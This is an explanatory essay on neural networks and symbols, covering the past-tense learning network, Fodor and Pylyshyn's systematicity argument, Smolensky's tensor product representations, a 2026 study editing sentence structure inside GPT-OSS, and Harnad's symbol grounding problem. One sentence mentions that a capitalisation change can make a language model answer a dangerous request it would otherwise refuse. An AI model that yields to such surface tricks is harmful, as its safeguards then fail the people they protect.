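Here aⱼ is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from j to i. The output unit then switches on with probability

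p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T))

where θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random its behaviour is. A total far above the threshold almost always switches the unit on.

In training, the network receives the pattern for "come", and the learning procedure compares its output with the pattern for "came", unit by unit. If an output unit is off but should be on, the procedure adds 1 to the weight of each connection it receives from an active input unit and lowers its threshold by 1. If an output unit is on but should be off, the procedure does the reverse. Output units that are correct keep their weights. Rosenblatt had developed this method for the perceptron.

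Rumelhart and McClelland used a smaller network, with eight input and eight output units, to show how this procedure handles exceptions. Every input has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 258 becomes 257. Of the 18 possible inputs, only 147 is an exception, and it stays 147. They first trained the network on just 258 and 147, and after 20 rounds it got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. Ten rounds later it was regularising the exception, turning 147 into 148. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

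An invented example shows how one set of weights can do both. Suppose output unit 7 has a threshold of zero and receives −3 from input 7, +3 from input 8, +2 from input 1, +2 from input 4 and nothing from the others. The input 147 gives it a total of +1, so it tends to switch on, as the exception requires. The regular inputs 157 and 247 each give it −1, so it tends to stay off. No single weight stores the exception. The +2 from input 1 also pushes the network towards a mistake on 157, which it avoids only because the −3 is larger in size.

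### What the network got right and wrong

For the full network, Rumelhart and McClelland used 506 verbs. They trained it ten times on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, including "come", "go" and "give". They then added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained the network 190 more times on all 420. They kept the other 86 verbs for testing.

The network did well on the first ten verbs, but when 410 more were added, its performance on the irregular verbs fell. For about 20 rounds of training, it favoured regularised forms of these verbs over the correct ones. Its performance then recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

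In this part of the study, Rumelhart and McClelland gave the network a few candidates for each verb, such as "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved", and measured how well its output matched each one, rather than letting it produce forms freely. Forms like "gived" were stronger early on, and forms like "gaved" caught up later. Children's errors shift in a similar way, from "goed" towards "wented".

The 86 new verbs were a harder test because the network had to generate the sounds itself. It produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", so it had learned some of the patterns among irregular verbs. It also used the three pronunciations of the regular ending correctly, as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted". But it produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "typeded" for "type", and gave no clear answer for six verbs, including "jump" and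 "soak".

The network's answers included the correct form for 60 of the 72 new regular verbs, but that form was the only answer for just 48. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the network did no worse than children, who had given regular past tenses for only 51% of Berko's invented verbs. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted the other 24 verbs as failures. They pointed out that children outgrow such failures, and that no adult is stumped by the past tense of "soak". Their stricter count is the better test of whether the network had mastered the past tense.

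### Smolensky's approximate symbols

Rumelhart and McClelland regarded a rule as only a description of what the network does. Smolensky developed this view into a general theory of symbols and networks in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). In the past-tense network, each unit that helps represent "go" stands for a combination of features that speakers have no word for. Smolensky calls this the subconceptual level and places it between concepts and neurons. He warns against treating the units as neurons, partly because they have no positions in space.

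Smolensky compares the relation between subconceptual and symbolic descriptions to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a ball well, but it is an approximation to laws at a finer level. Similarly, "add -ed" describes most of what the trained network does, but predicting "membled" requires the weights. If a network merely ran a symbolic program on unusual hardware, the symbolic description would be exact, and he says this would be a real defeat for his approach.

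People do sometimes follow explicit rules, as when a beginner in a foreign language recites a verb table. Rules stated in words are useful because people can share them, check each other's results, and apply them without experience. Smolensky attributes this kind of rule-following to a "conscious rule interpreter", and perception, fluent speech and practised skill to an "intuitive processor", which has no such rules.

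Both kinds of knowledge lie in the same connections. A network could store a spoken rule as a pattern that it can re-create, then carry out the rule one step at a time. With practice, other weights would produce the answer directly, before the network could retrieve the rule. Smolensky imagined a system that wrote mathematical proofs this way, in which intuition produced possible steps and the rule interpreter checked them. The Fermat project divided the work similarly, but its checker was a separate program.

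In 1988 this was a plan, since nobody could yet build a network that could interpret rules stated in words. Smolensky also acknowledged that researchers took the features in connectionist networks from existing theories and adapted them, often in ad hoc ways. The past-tense network's success therefore depended partly on linguists who had analysed speech sounds with symbols.

### Pinker and Prince's criticisms

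Pinker and Prince first criticized the way the network coded sounds. Oykangand, an Australian language, distinguishes *albal* ("straight") from *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"). Both words contain the same five triples, #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although sounds often swap places like this as languages change, as when "brid" became "bird". Coding the triples by features helps only a little. The network could also learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave every word unchanged, yet no language has such a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that the code was good enough for about 500 common English verbs. These objections therefore don't undermine their demonstration, but a theory of how people represent words has to cover more than those verbs.

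The order of the training verbs was a more serious problem, because it produced the dip. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first set and 80% of the second, and the network got worse at irregular verbs exactly when training moved to the second set. Rumelhart and McClelland had argued that a child's vocabulary also grows suddenly, adding many regular verbs. Pinker and Prince checked records of children's speech and found that about half of the verbs were regular, both before and after the children began to overregularise. The explanation doesn't fit plurals either, since children overregularise them even though most common nouns are regular from the start. A boy called Adam said "feet" nine times, beginning at age two, before he first said "foots" at three.

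Some words sound alike but have different past tenses. "Ring" becomes "rang", but "wring" becomes "wrung". "Lie" becomes "lied" when it means to tell an untruth and "lay" when it means to recline. The network receives only sounds, so it can't learn to treat "ring" and "wring" differently, however long it trains. A subtler case comes from baseball, where a batter who hits a catchable fly ball has "flied out", not "flown out". Pinker and Prince explain that irregular forms belong to verb roots. This verb comes from the noun "fly", so it has no irregular form.

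Extra units for meaning would not be enough for the network to handle "flied out". Pinker and Prince note that "come" and "go" keep their irregular past tenses in every figurative use, however far it strays from the original meaning. "Flied out" is regular because the verb comes from a noun, and the network would need to represent that.

They also argued that the network has no way to represent "any stem". It links particular sounds in the base form to particular sounds in the past tense, and has to learn separately that the rest of the word stays the same. The network may therefore produce no clear answer for a new verb that shares too little with the training verbs, which could be why it failed on "jump" and "soak". The lack of a general way to refer to a part, regardless of what fills it, is a bigger problem for sentences such as "John loves Mary".

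### A rule and a memory for exceptions

Pinker and Prince's alternative has two parts. For regular verbs, a rule adds a *d* sound to any stem. General rules of English pronunciation then turn the *d* into a *t* after sounds such as *k*, or insert a vowel before it if the stem ends in *t* or *d*. The same adjustments apply to the plural, as in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses", and to adjectives such as "hooked" and "horned". A network trained only on the past tense would have to learn the adjustments again for each of these other endings.

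Irregular past tenses are stored in memory, and a stored form blocks the rule. This would explain why the ten most frequent English verbs are all irregular, since people hear those forms often enough to remember them. Many less frequent irregular verbs belong to families, such as "blow", "grow" and "throw", which are easier to memorise. Storage in memory would also explain why "forwent" sounds odd even to people who say "forgo", whereas a rare regular verb sounds no stranger in the past tense than in the present. Pinker later proposed that this memory works by association, much like a network, which narrowed the dispute to the regular verbs.

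Overregularisation doesn't decide between the two accounts. Pinker and Prince sketched a program that learns explicit candidate rules and scores each one by multiplying how well it fits the verb by its strength. After a little training, the pattern that turns "speak" into "spoke" might score 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and the regular rule 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A few more regular verbs raise the regular rule's strength from 2 to 4 and its score to 0.8, and the program starts producing "speaked". The error comes from competition between patterns that grow stronger with use, which both rules and weights can provide.

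### Later networks and new tests

Researchers soon found that the dip didn't depend on a sudden change in the training verbs. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman observed that children go back and forth on individual irregular verbs at different times. In 1991 they reported similar small dips in a network that had an extra layer of units and was trained without a sudden change in verbs.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with an encoder–decoder network, a design from machine translation. The encoder reads the base form one sound at a time and learns its own embedding vector, a list of numbers, for each sound. The decoder writes the past tense one sound at a time and can look back at any part of the input. The probability that it turns "come" into "came" is

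p(came | come) = p(k | come) × p(A | k, come) × p(m | kA, come) × p(end | kAm, come)

This removes the problem with *albal* and *albalbal*, because the network keeps the sounds in order. It can also produce any string, so researchers don't have to supply candidates. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that such networks learn the correct generalisations about English verbs and often make humanlike errors.

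The second conclusion has held up less well. *Are we there yet?* (2019) trained the same kind of network many times and compared it with people on invented verbs. The match varied between training runs, and even the combined results fitted people's answers less well than an older rule-based model did. In 2020, Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez tested German plurals, where no single ending accounts for most nouns. The networks extended the most common ending but didn't reproduce the variety in people's answers.

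Spanish gives a similar result. The verb *poner*, "to put", has the stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive, but not in *pones* ("you put"). Speakers often don't extend this stem change to invented verbs, so researchers disagree about whether speakers have learned it as a general pattern. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, do tend to extend it. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared five network designs with people on the same items, and varied how common verbs with this pattern were in training. The networks could learn the pattern, but none extended it as people do.

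Other recent work uses Japanese. *When Irregularity Helps* (2026) notes that hiragana spelling shows the sound changes of the past tense directly, so a network can learn them from written characters without a hand-made sound code. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) isolates a rare failure in networks trained on such verbs. Leaving aside the two best-known irregular verbs, its 3,958 verbs include 157 irregular ones, in groups of 119, 37 and 1, and the group of one gives a network nothing to generalise from.

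One of the networks in that study has a mechanism for copying characters from the input, which is relevant to Pinker and Prince's complaint about stems. In 2022, Ling Liu and Mans Hulden found that standard transformers trained on a limited number of words almost completely failed to inflect new ones. Adding made-up words that encouraged copying helped. Pinker and Prince had predicted that networks could overcome some of their faults only by adopting parts of the symbolic theory, and a built-in tendency to copy the stem is arguably such a part.

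The objection to the sound coding no longer applies, and the objection to the training order refutes only the original explanation of the dip. The argument from "ring" and "wring" still holds for any network that receives sounds alone, including Kirov and Cotterell's, but not for one that also receives the context. The strongest remaining criticism is that networks often generalize differently from people. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it was unclear which side had won. They credited the original network with shifting research on language towards the statistics of what people hear.

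### What "the knowledge is in the weights" explains

The past-tense network stores what it has learned in 211,600 weights and 460 thresholds, and uses them to compute each output from its input in a single pass. This explains how it can store regular verbs, families such as "weep" and "creep", and isolated exceptions together, and why it can produce a past tense for a verb it was not trained on. It also explains why new learning can damage old knowledge, as when adding hundreds of regular verbs to the training disrupted "went".

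Saying that the network's knowledge is in its weights is less helpful for explaining how it stores any particular verb. Adding "went" to the training set changes the weights the network needs, but as Rumelhart and McClelland point out, the size and pattern of that change depend on the other verbs in the set, so nothing fixed in the network corresponds to "went". And a network that gives "mailed" as the past tense of "mail" and one that gives "membled" both have their knowledge in their weights, so this description doesn't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. An explanation must also include the sound code, the training verbs and the design of the network.

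It also doesn't settle what kind of process the weights carry out. Kirov and Cotterell couldn't tell whether their trained networks used one route for all verbs or separate routes for regular and irregular ones. A network might have learned something like the rule and memory that Pinker and Prince proposed. Researchers could test this by damaging parts of a trained network and checking whether it can lose the past tense of one kind of verb but keep the other. Some neuropsychologists have reported this separation in people with brain damage, but others dispute those results.

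## "John loves Mary" in a neural network

The past-tense network handled one verb at a time, so it didn't have to track who did what to whom. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, and anyone who understands one can understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that this rules out neural networks as theories of thought, except as descriptions of the hardware on which symbols run. Smolensky soon showed in theory how a network could distinguish the two sentences. In 2026, he and three colleagues reported editing the structure of a sentence inside a language model.

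### The argument from systematicity

A tourist can memorise "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that native speakers don't have gaps like this, and they think the same is true of thought. Their argument starts from this systematicity and has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
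2. Thinking something requires a state that represents it. Supporters of neural networks accept this.
3. If the two representations consist of the same parts in different positions, a mind that can form one can form the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn know of no other explanation.
4. Representations in a neural network have no such parts. They are nodes, and the only relation between nodes is that activity in one affects activity in another.
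5. A network could therefore easily have one of the thoughts without the other, and it would be a coincidence if every mind had both.
6. So, at the level where it represents things, the mind is a symbol system and not a neural network.

Step 4 can be illustrated with two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbol machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever it finds one of the form "P and Q", it writes P. The expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A". The network has a node labeled "A and B", which excites another node labeled "A". Only the labels have parts, and the network would behave the same way without them. Such a network could infer that John went to the store from a sentence about two or four people, but not from one about three. Spreading each node over many units doesn't help, because the parts of the pattern still needn't represent parts of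 the thought.

The argument from systematicity is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on the facts being right and on the lack of a rival explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim that thought is systematic to animals. They doubt that any creature can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle but be unable to learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square, although they offer this as a bet and cite no experiments. In the 1990s, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa questioned whether symbols explain systematicity. Symbols make it easy to build a systematic mind but don't guarantee one, because a symbol system can also have gaps, for example if its grammar allows "John" only as a subject.

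### Why a set of active units isn't enough

Suppose a network has one unit for John, one for loving and one for Mary. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both activate all three. The binding problem here is how to represent who loves whom. The neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg raised the binding problem for the brain in 1981, and his answer relied on the timing of neurons' activity.

One repair is to have a separate unit for each person in each role, such as John-subject and Mary-object. This distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn show that it fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally". That sentence activates John-subject, Bill-subject, Mary-object, Sally-object, loves and hates. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six units, because none of them indicates whether John loves Mary or Sally.

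More specific units would fix this, such as one for being the subject of "loves Mary". But the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even these units couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

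Within a single sentence, the repair also fails to explain systematicity. The John-subject and John-object units share part of a name, but in the network they are no more closely related than either is to a unit for having a handle, so a network could have one without the other.

One could instead build each unit's content from parts, with one part for John, another for the role, and rules for combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this would "give up the game", since parts and rules of combination are what they mean by a symbol system. So if a network's representations lack this structure, the network can't explain systematicity, and if they have it, the network merely implements a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to networks as theories of implementation, but they don't think such a theory replaces psychology, any more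 than a theory of molecules replaces geology.

### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky, who had argued in 1988 that symbols only approximate what networks do, looked for a way between the two options. He presented his proposal, the tensor product representation, in 1987 and published it in full in 1990. It starts by dividing a structure into fillers, here John and Mary, and roles, here agent (the one who loves) and patient (the one who is loved). Each filler and each role has its own pattern of activity:

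- John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1)
- agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1)

Adding the patterns for the people loses the order. John + Mary is (1, 1), and so is Mary + John. Adding a pattern for "loves" wouldn't help, since it would change both sums by the same amount.

Smolensky multiplies before he adds. The tensor product of a filler f and a role r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid that contains every number in f times every number in r, so the cell in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these grids:

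```
"John loves Mary"
John ⊗ agent     Mary ⊗ patient      Sum
    1 0               0 0            1 0
    0 0       +       0 1      =     0 1

"Mary loves John"
Mary ⊗ agent     John ⊗ patient      Sum
    0 0               0 1            0 1
    1 0       +       0 0      =     1 0
```

The sums differ. To find the agent, one multiplies each row of the sum, entry by entry, by the agent pattern, (1, 0), and adds the products within each row. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the second gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the pattern for John. For "Mary loves John", the same procedure gives (0, 1), the pattern for Mary.

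With these numbers, each cell is in effect a unit for one person in one role, which is the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already criticised. The proposal becomes more interesting when the patterns are distributed. Let John and agent both be (1, 1), and let Mary and patient both be (1, −1):

```
"John loves Mary"
John ⊗ agent     Mary ⊗ patient      Sum
    1  1              1 -1           2  0
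    1  1      +      -1  1     =     0  2

"Mary loves John"
Mary ⊗ agent     John ⊗ patient      Sum
    1  1              1 -1           2  0
   -1 -1      +       1 -1     =     0 -2
```

No single cell represents John or the agent, but one can still recover both. Multiplying the first sum by the agent pattern, (1, 1), gives (2, 2). The agent pattern times itself is 1 + 1 = 2, so dividing by 2 gives (1, 1), which is John. The same steps turn the second sum into (2, −2) and then (1, −1), which is Mary. If the role patterns overlap, the readout must use slightly different patterns, but it is still exact as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

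In this scheme, the representations of John as agent and John as patient are related because both use the same pattern for John. A network with patterns for 1,000 people and six roles can represent 6,000 person-role pairs using those 1,006 patterns. If it can represent "John loves Mary", it already has everything it needs to represent "Mary loves John". When one clause says that John loves someone and another says that Bill hates someone, the network can use separate roles for each clause to avoid confusing who loves with who hates. A filler can also be a whole structure, such as "John loves Mary" in "Sally knows that John loves Mary", although this makes the grid larger in the basic scheme.

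Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that constituents like these have no causal effects. When a symbol machine writes "John loves Mary" on its tape, it also writes "John", and the machine can respond to that word. The last network has only four activity levels, 2, 0, 0 and 2, and these cause whatever happens next. The grid for John as agent appears nowhere in the network. We can describe the sum as containing that grid, but we could also split the sum in other ways, such as into one grid with a single 2 in the top left and another with a single 2 in the bottom right. Fodor and McLaughlin added that a network doesn't have to use representations of this kind, so Smolensky had shown that a network could be systematic but hadn't explained why minds are.

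The first complaint relies on a strict idea of what counts as a part. If a plane flies north-east, its northward speed explains when it crosses a border to the north, although the plane has only one motion. Similarly, a network's behaviour could depend on the John-as-agent component of its activity even though no separate group of units holds that component. Experiments can test whether it does by changing that component, leaving the others alone, and checking whether the network's answer changes in the right way.

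### Training networks on new combinations

Smolensky designed his representations by hand. For a long time, networks that had to learn from examples did badly with new combinations. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow simple written commands. The networks mostly failed when a verb they had learned on its own, such as "jump", appeared in a longer command. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object.

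Lake and Baroni got much better results in 2023 by changing the training. They trained their network on a long series of small invented languages, each with a few examples and some new expressions to interpret, so it had to learn how to combine newly introduced words. They then tested people and the network on a language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time and the network about 82%, and both made similar kinds of mistakes. The same approach failed when a task required longer outputs than those in the training. Tim Woydt and colleagues disputed the result in 2025, arguing that such networks manage these tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow version of the training set-up, and that no network had yet learned humanlike systematicity.

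Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at large language models. They argue that networks now meet the criteria that people once used as evidence for symbols in the mind, if we hold networks and people to the same standard. One criterion is combining familiar elements in new ways, as when a model writes a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Another is productivity, the ability to produce and understand unlimited new sentences. Even with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and they were mostly grammatical. The last criterion is learning a rule from a few examples, which language models can do within a single prompt.

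Griffiths and colleagues concede that a better network design isn't enough. Networks trained from scratch still tend not to generalise systematically, even if their training data are perfectly systematic. Language models also have odd lapses, and a change in capitalisation can make one answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. But people aren't perfectly systematic either, and Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between people and networks is smaller than it has ever been.

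Language models can write millions of lines of computer-checked mathematics, so it is hard to argue that they can't keep track of which symbol goes where. But correct output doesn't show how they do it.

In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the early layers, some heads replaced each word with something like a variable, based on whether it matched another word. Later heads predicted the next variable in the pattern, and others then retrieved the word it stood for. When the researchers altered the activity of these heads, the models' answers changed accordingly. These results suggest that the models use something like symbols, but they don't show how the models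 represent a whole sentence.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks use tensor products without anyone having built them in. Linzen and Smolensky are the other two authors. Their method, DISCOVER, takes a network that turns an input into a vector E, and tries to reproduce that vector with the formula

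E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sum comes from Smolensky. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, because a network could use the same structure in different coordinates. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains. A training procedure then adjusts the patterns for the fillers and roles, along with W and b, until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the network's. The researchers then replace E with the formula's vector and run the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right output, the formula has captured the information needed for that output.

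They first tried this on small networks that reverse a list of letters, such as Q M Z C. Letters were the fillers, and they compared five ways of assigning roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Both directions | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
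| Neighbours | between # and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and # |
| No order | present | present | present | present |

The neighbour scheme uses the same idea as the triples in the past-tense network, with # marking the edge of the list. With positions counted from both ends, at least 99.98% of the outputs were still right in each of the ten trained networks. Counting from the right did nearly as well, which makes sense for a network that has to start its answer with the last letter. Counting from the left did badly, and the formula failed without any information about order.

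The formula could easily have failed under every scheme, because it puts strict limits on the vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. Few of the functions that a neural network can compute have this property. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't alone explain the success, because the neighbour scheme did worse than the two-way scheme despite having 729 roles rather than 21.

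McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. The two-way scheme averaged over 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, the scheme without order also worked well. Networks therefore seem to encode order when the task requires it.

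### Seven language models

The researchers then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. All were small enough to run on a single graphics chip, so they were much less capable than the leading models of 2026. In each layer, a language model produces a separate vector for every word and punctuation mark. The researchers chose the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence because it is the first that can contain information about the whole sentence.

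They trained another network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it was always right, including about who helped whom, even when it received vectors from the formula with subject, verb and object as the roles. For sentences with more varied grammar, counting positions from both ends worked better than using grammatical roles. The full stop therefore seems to hold mostly word order rather than grammar.

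This part of the study shows that the language models contain the information in a particular form, but not that they use it. A separate network extracted the information, and it could have found something that doesn't affect the language models' output. McCoy and colleagues therefore studied one of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, while it did six tasks. It solved arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drew conclusions from syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs, and rewrote sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions.

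This time they replaced the model's vectors for the input in all 25 layers, except those for the fixed instructions, and GPT-OSS wrote its answer from the replacements. The best role scheme treated each word's vector as a record of that word and every word before it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role of a subject noun relative to the verb. With this scheme, GPT-OSS's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Schemes in which each vector represented only its own word did worse.

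### Moving "clever"

If GPT-OSS depends on these components, changing one of them should change its answer in a predictable way. Take the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To make the lawyer clever instead, the researchers subtract one component from the model's vectors and add another:

new vector = old vector − W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective)

They do this in every layer, for every word whose vector should contain "clever", using the right role for each word. GPT-OSS then responds as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". If its task is to make the sentence passive, the correct answer changes from "the lawyer was helped by the clever doctor" to "the clever lawyer was helped by the doctor".

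McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and 90.3% worked on average. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time, moving a relative clause 96%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89%. Changing a number in a sum worked 98% of the time. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, for instance, should change the answer from −14 to −34.

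They also checked whether the edits moved words to a new grammatical role or just to a new place in line. In both of these sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and moving it to "librarian" makes it the eighth:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

The move makes "popular" describe the object of the main verb only in the first sentence. If the edits worked by position alone, the edit for either sentence would also work on the other. For this pair, each edit worked every time on its own sentence and never on the other. But for some sentences with relative clauses, an edit meant for a different structure worked up to 61% of the time, so position seems to play some part too.

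These results weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection. The component for "clever" in the subject has no units of its own, and an edit changes every number in the vector, yet GPT-OSS's answers change as if someone had moved a word. Anyone who still insists that only the whole vector causes anything is disagreeing about what counts as a part, not about how the network behaves.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about John-subject and John-object requires a different test, because the network might have learned a separate vector for every pair. McCoy and colleagues left certain pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might include "scientist" only in roles other than subject. If the network treated each pair as a separate item, the formula could not predict the missing ones. With three pairs missing from a list, it could only guess the order of three letters, and would be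 right one time in six. The formula did much better than guessing for nearly all the networks, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS the main exception. In a preliminary check on three of the language models, it got 86–90% right with five missing pairs, where guesses would be right less than 1% of the time. It needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary, and without one it scored zero.

### What the experimenters supply

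DISCOVER has to be given the roles. For each of GPT-OSS's tasks, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure that assigned a role to every word, using what they knew about grammar, logic or Python. In arithmetic, a digit's role included whether it was negative and which operators had come before it. They had therefore already done some of the analysis that we would like to explain by studying the network. The risk is smaller than it may seem, because the training compares the formula's vectors with GPT-OSS's, not with the correct answers. A role that made no difference to GPT-OSS would make no difference to the vectors the formula learned to produce.

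But the roles that fit may be richer than those the network uses. A formula that counts from both ends can fit a network that counts only from the left, because it can ignore the count from the right. So a good fit shows that some set of fillers and roles describes the network, but not that this set is the simplest. Other schemes for combining vectors are special cases of the formula, and DISCOVER can't distinguish them. A short symbolic program could also do every task perfectly. One would most expect to find symbols in such tasks, and the results may be different for ordinary conversation.

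The vectors are also active states, not the network's stored knowledge. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to that of a biologist who describes a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. They don't claim that GPT-OSS actually multiplies fillers by roles. Its weights must contain whatever produces these vectors, but nobody has yet shown how the weights produce them.

### Symbols implemented, approximated or only described

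Fodor and Pylyshyn could read these findings as a victory, since a network that handles sentences well turns out to have constituents and so, on their view, implements a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues prefer Smolensky's view that the match is only approximate, which they call limitivism. They note that about a tenth of the edits to GPT-OSS failed. They also point to an odd result with the full stops, where the network that reconstructed the more varied sentences from GPT-OSS's middle layer was right 71% of the time with the real vectors but 96% with the formula's imitations. They infer that the real vectors have the structure only roughly, and that the formula produces a cleaner version of it.

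This is a reasonable interpretation, but it doesn't rule out implementation. An edit can fail because the formula's estimate of a component is poor, even if the network uses that component exactly. The 71% could reflect a precise structure plus noise, and Fodor and Pylyshyn always expected symbols in a brain to run on noisy hardware. Systematic errors would be better evidence for approximation. According to Griffiths and colleagues, knowledge about the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. This wouldn't happen in a process that responded only to the form of the premises. DISCOVER has yet to show whether the vectors in such cases depart from the formula in a way that explains the mistake.

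A third possibility is that symbols belong only in the description of the task. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, use symbols mainly at the top of Marr's three levels. On their account, logic and grammar describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, and networks approximate the solutions by subsymbolic means. They left open how symbolic those means are. In GPT-OSS, on these six tasks, the symbols now seem to exist in more than our description, because otherwise the edits to its vectors would probably have worked less often. The idea that networks approximate symbolic solutions fits the evidence best so far, but mainly because it is compatible with both the successes and the failures.

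None of the three readings provides the mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, one that makes every mind systematic. GPT-OSS acquired its structure in training, and training may supply it only for combinations like those in the data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this explains failures like the one with "hedgehog". They illustrate it with an older system, word2vec, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to the vector for "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. Language models also learn from trillions of words produced by people who already spoke systematically, whereas Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner gets 10 million to 100 million words. Children may therefore need some built-in tendency towards structure that language models can do without.

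## Turning sensory images into symbols

McCoy and colleagues could make GPT-OSS treat the lawyer, instead of the doctor, as clever, but nothing in their formula connects the component for "clever" with clever people. Similarly, only a person reading the theorem prover's proof knows that CUP stands for a cup. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, without an outside interpreter. He proposed that a mind converts sensory images into symbols in stages, and that neural networks do much of the converting.

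### A dictionary that explains Chinese in Chinese

A mind that contained only symbols would be in the position of a person with no first language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "striped horse", the entry for "horse" consists of more characters, and looking up words only ever leads to more characters. A codebreaker might make progress by using word frequencies and what she knows about other languages and the world, but Harnad argues that the task is impossible for someone with no first language, even with every book ever written in Chinese.

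Harnad also drew on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. But those who accept this reply still have to explain what connects the system's symbol for a horse with horses.

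Fodor answered that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this skipped the hardest part, which is picking out what a symbol refers to, such as a horse, from everything else that reaches the senses. But not every word needs its own connection to the world. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks, with a link from each defining word to the word it defines. They calculated that about 1% of the words are enough to define all the others.

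### From a retinal image to "zebra"

Harnad separates people's ability to discriminate, such as judging how alike two horses look, from their ability to identify, such as calling each of them a horse.

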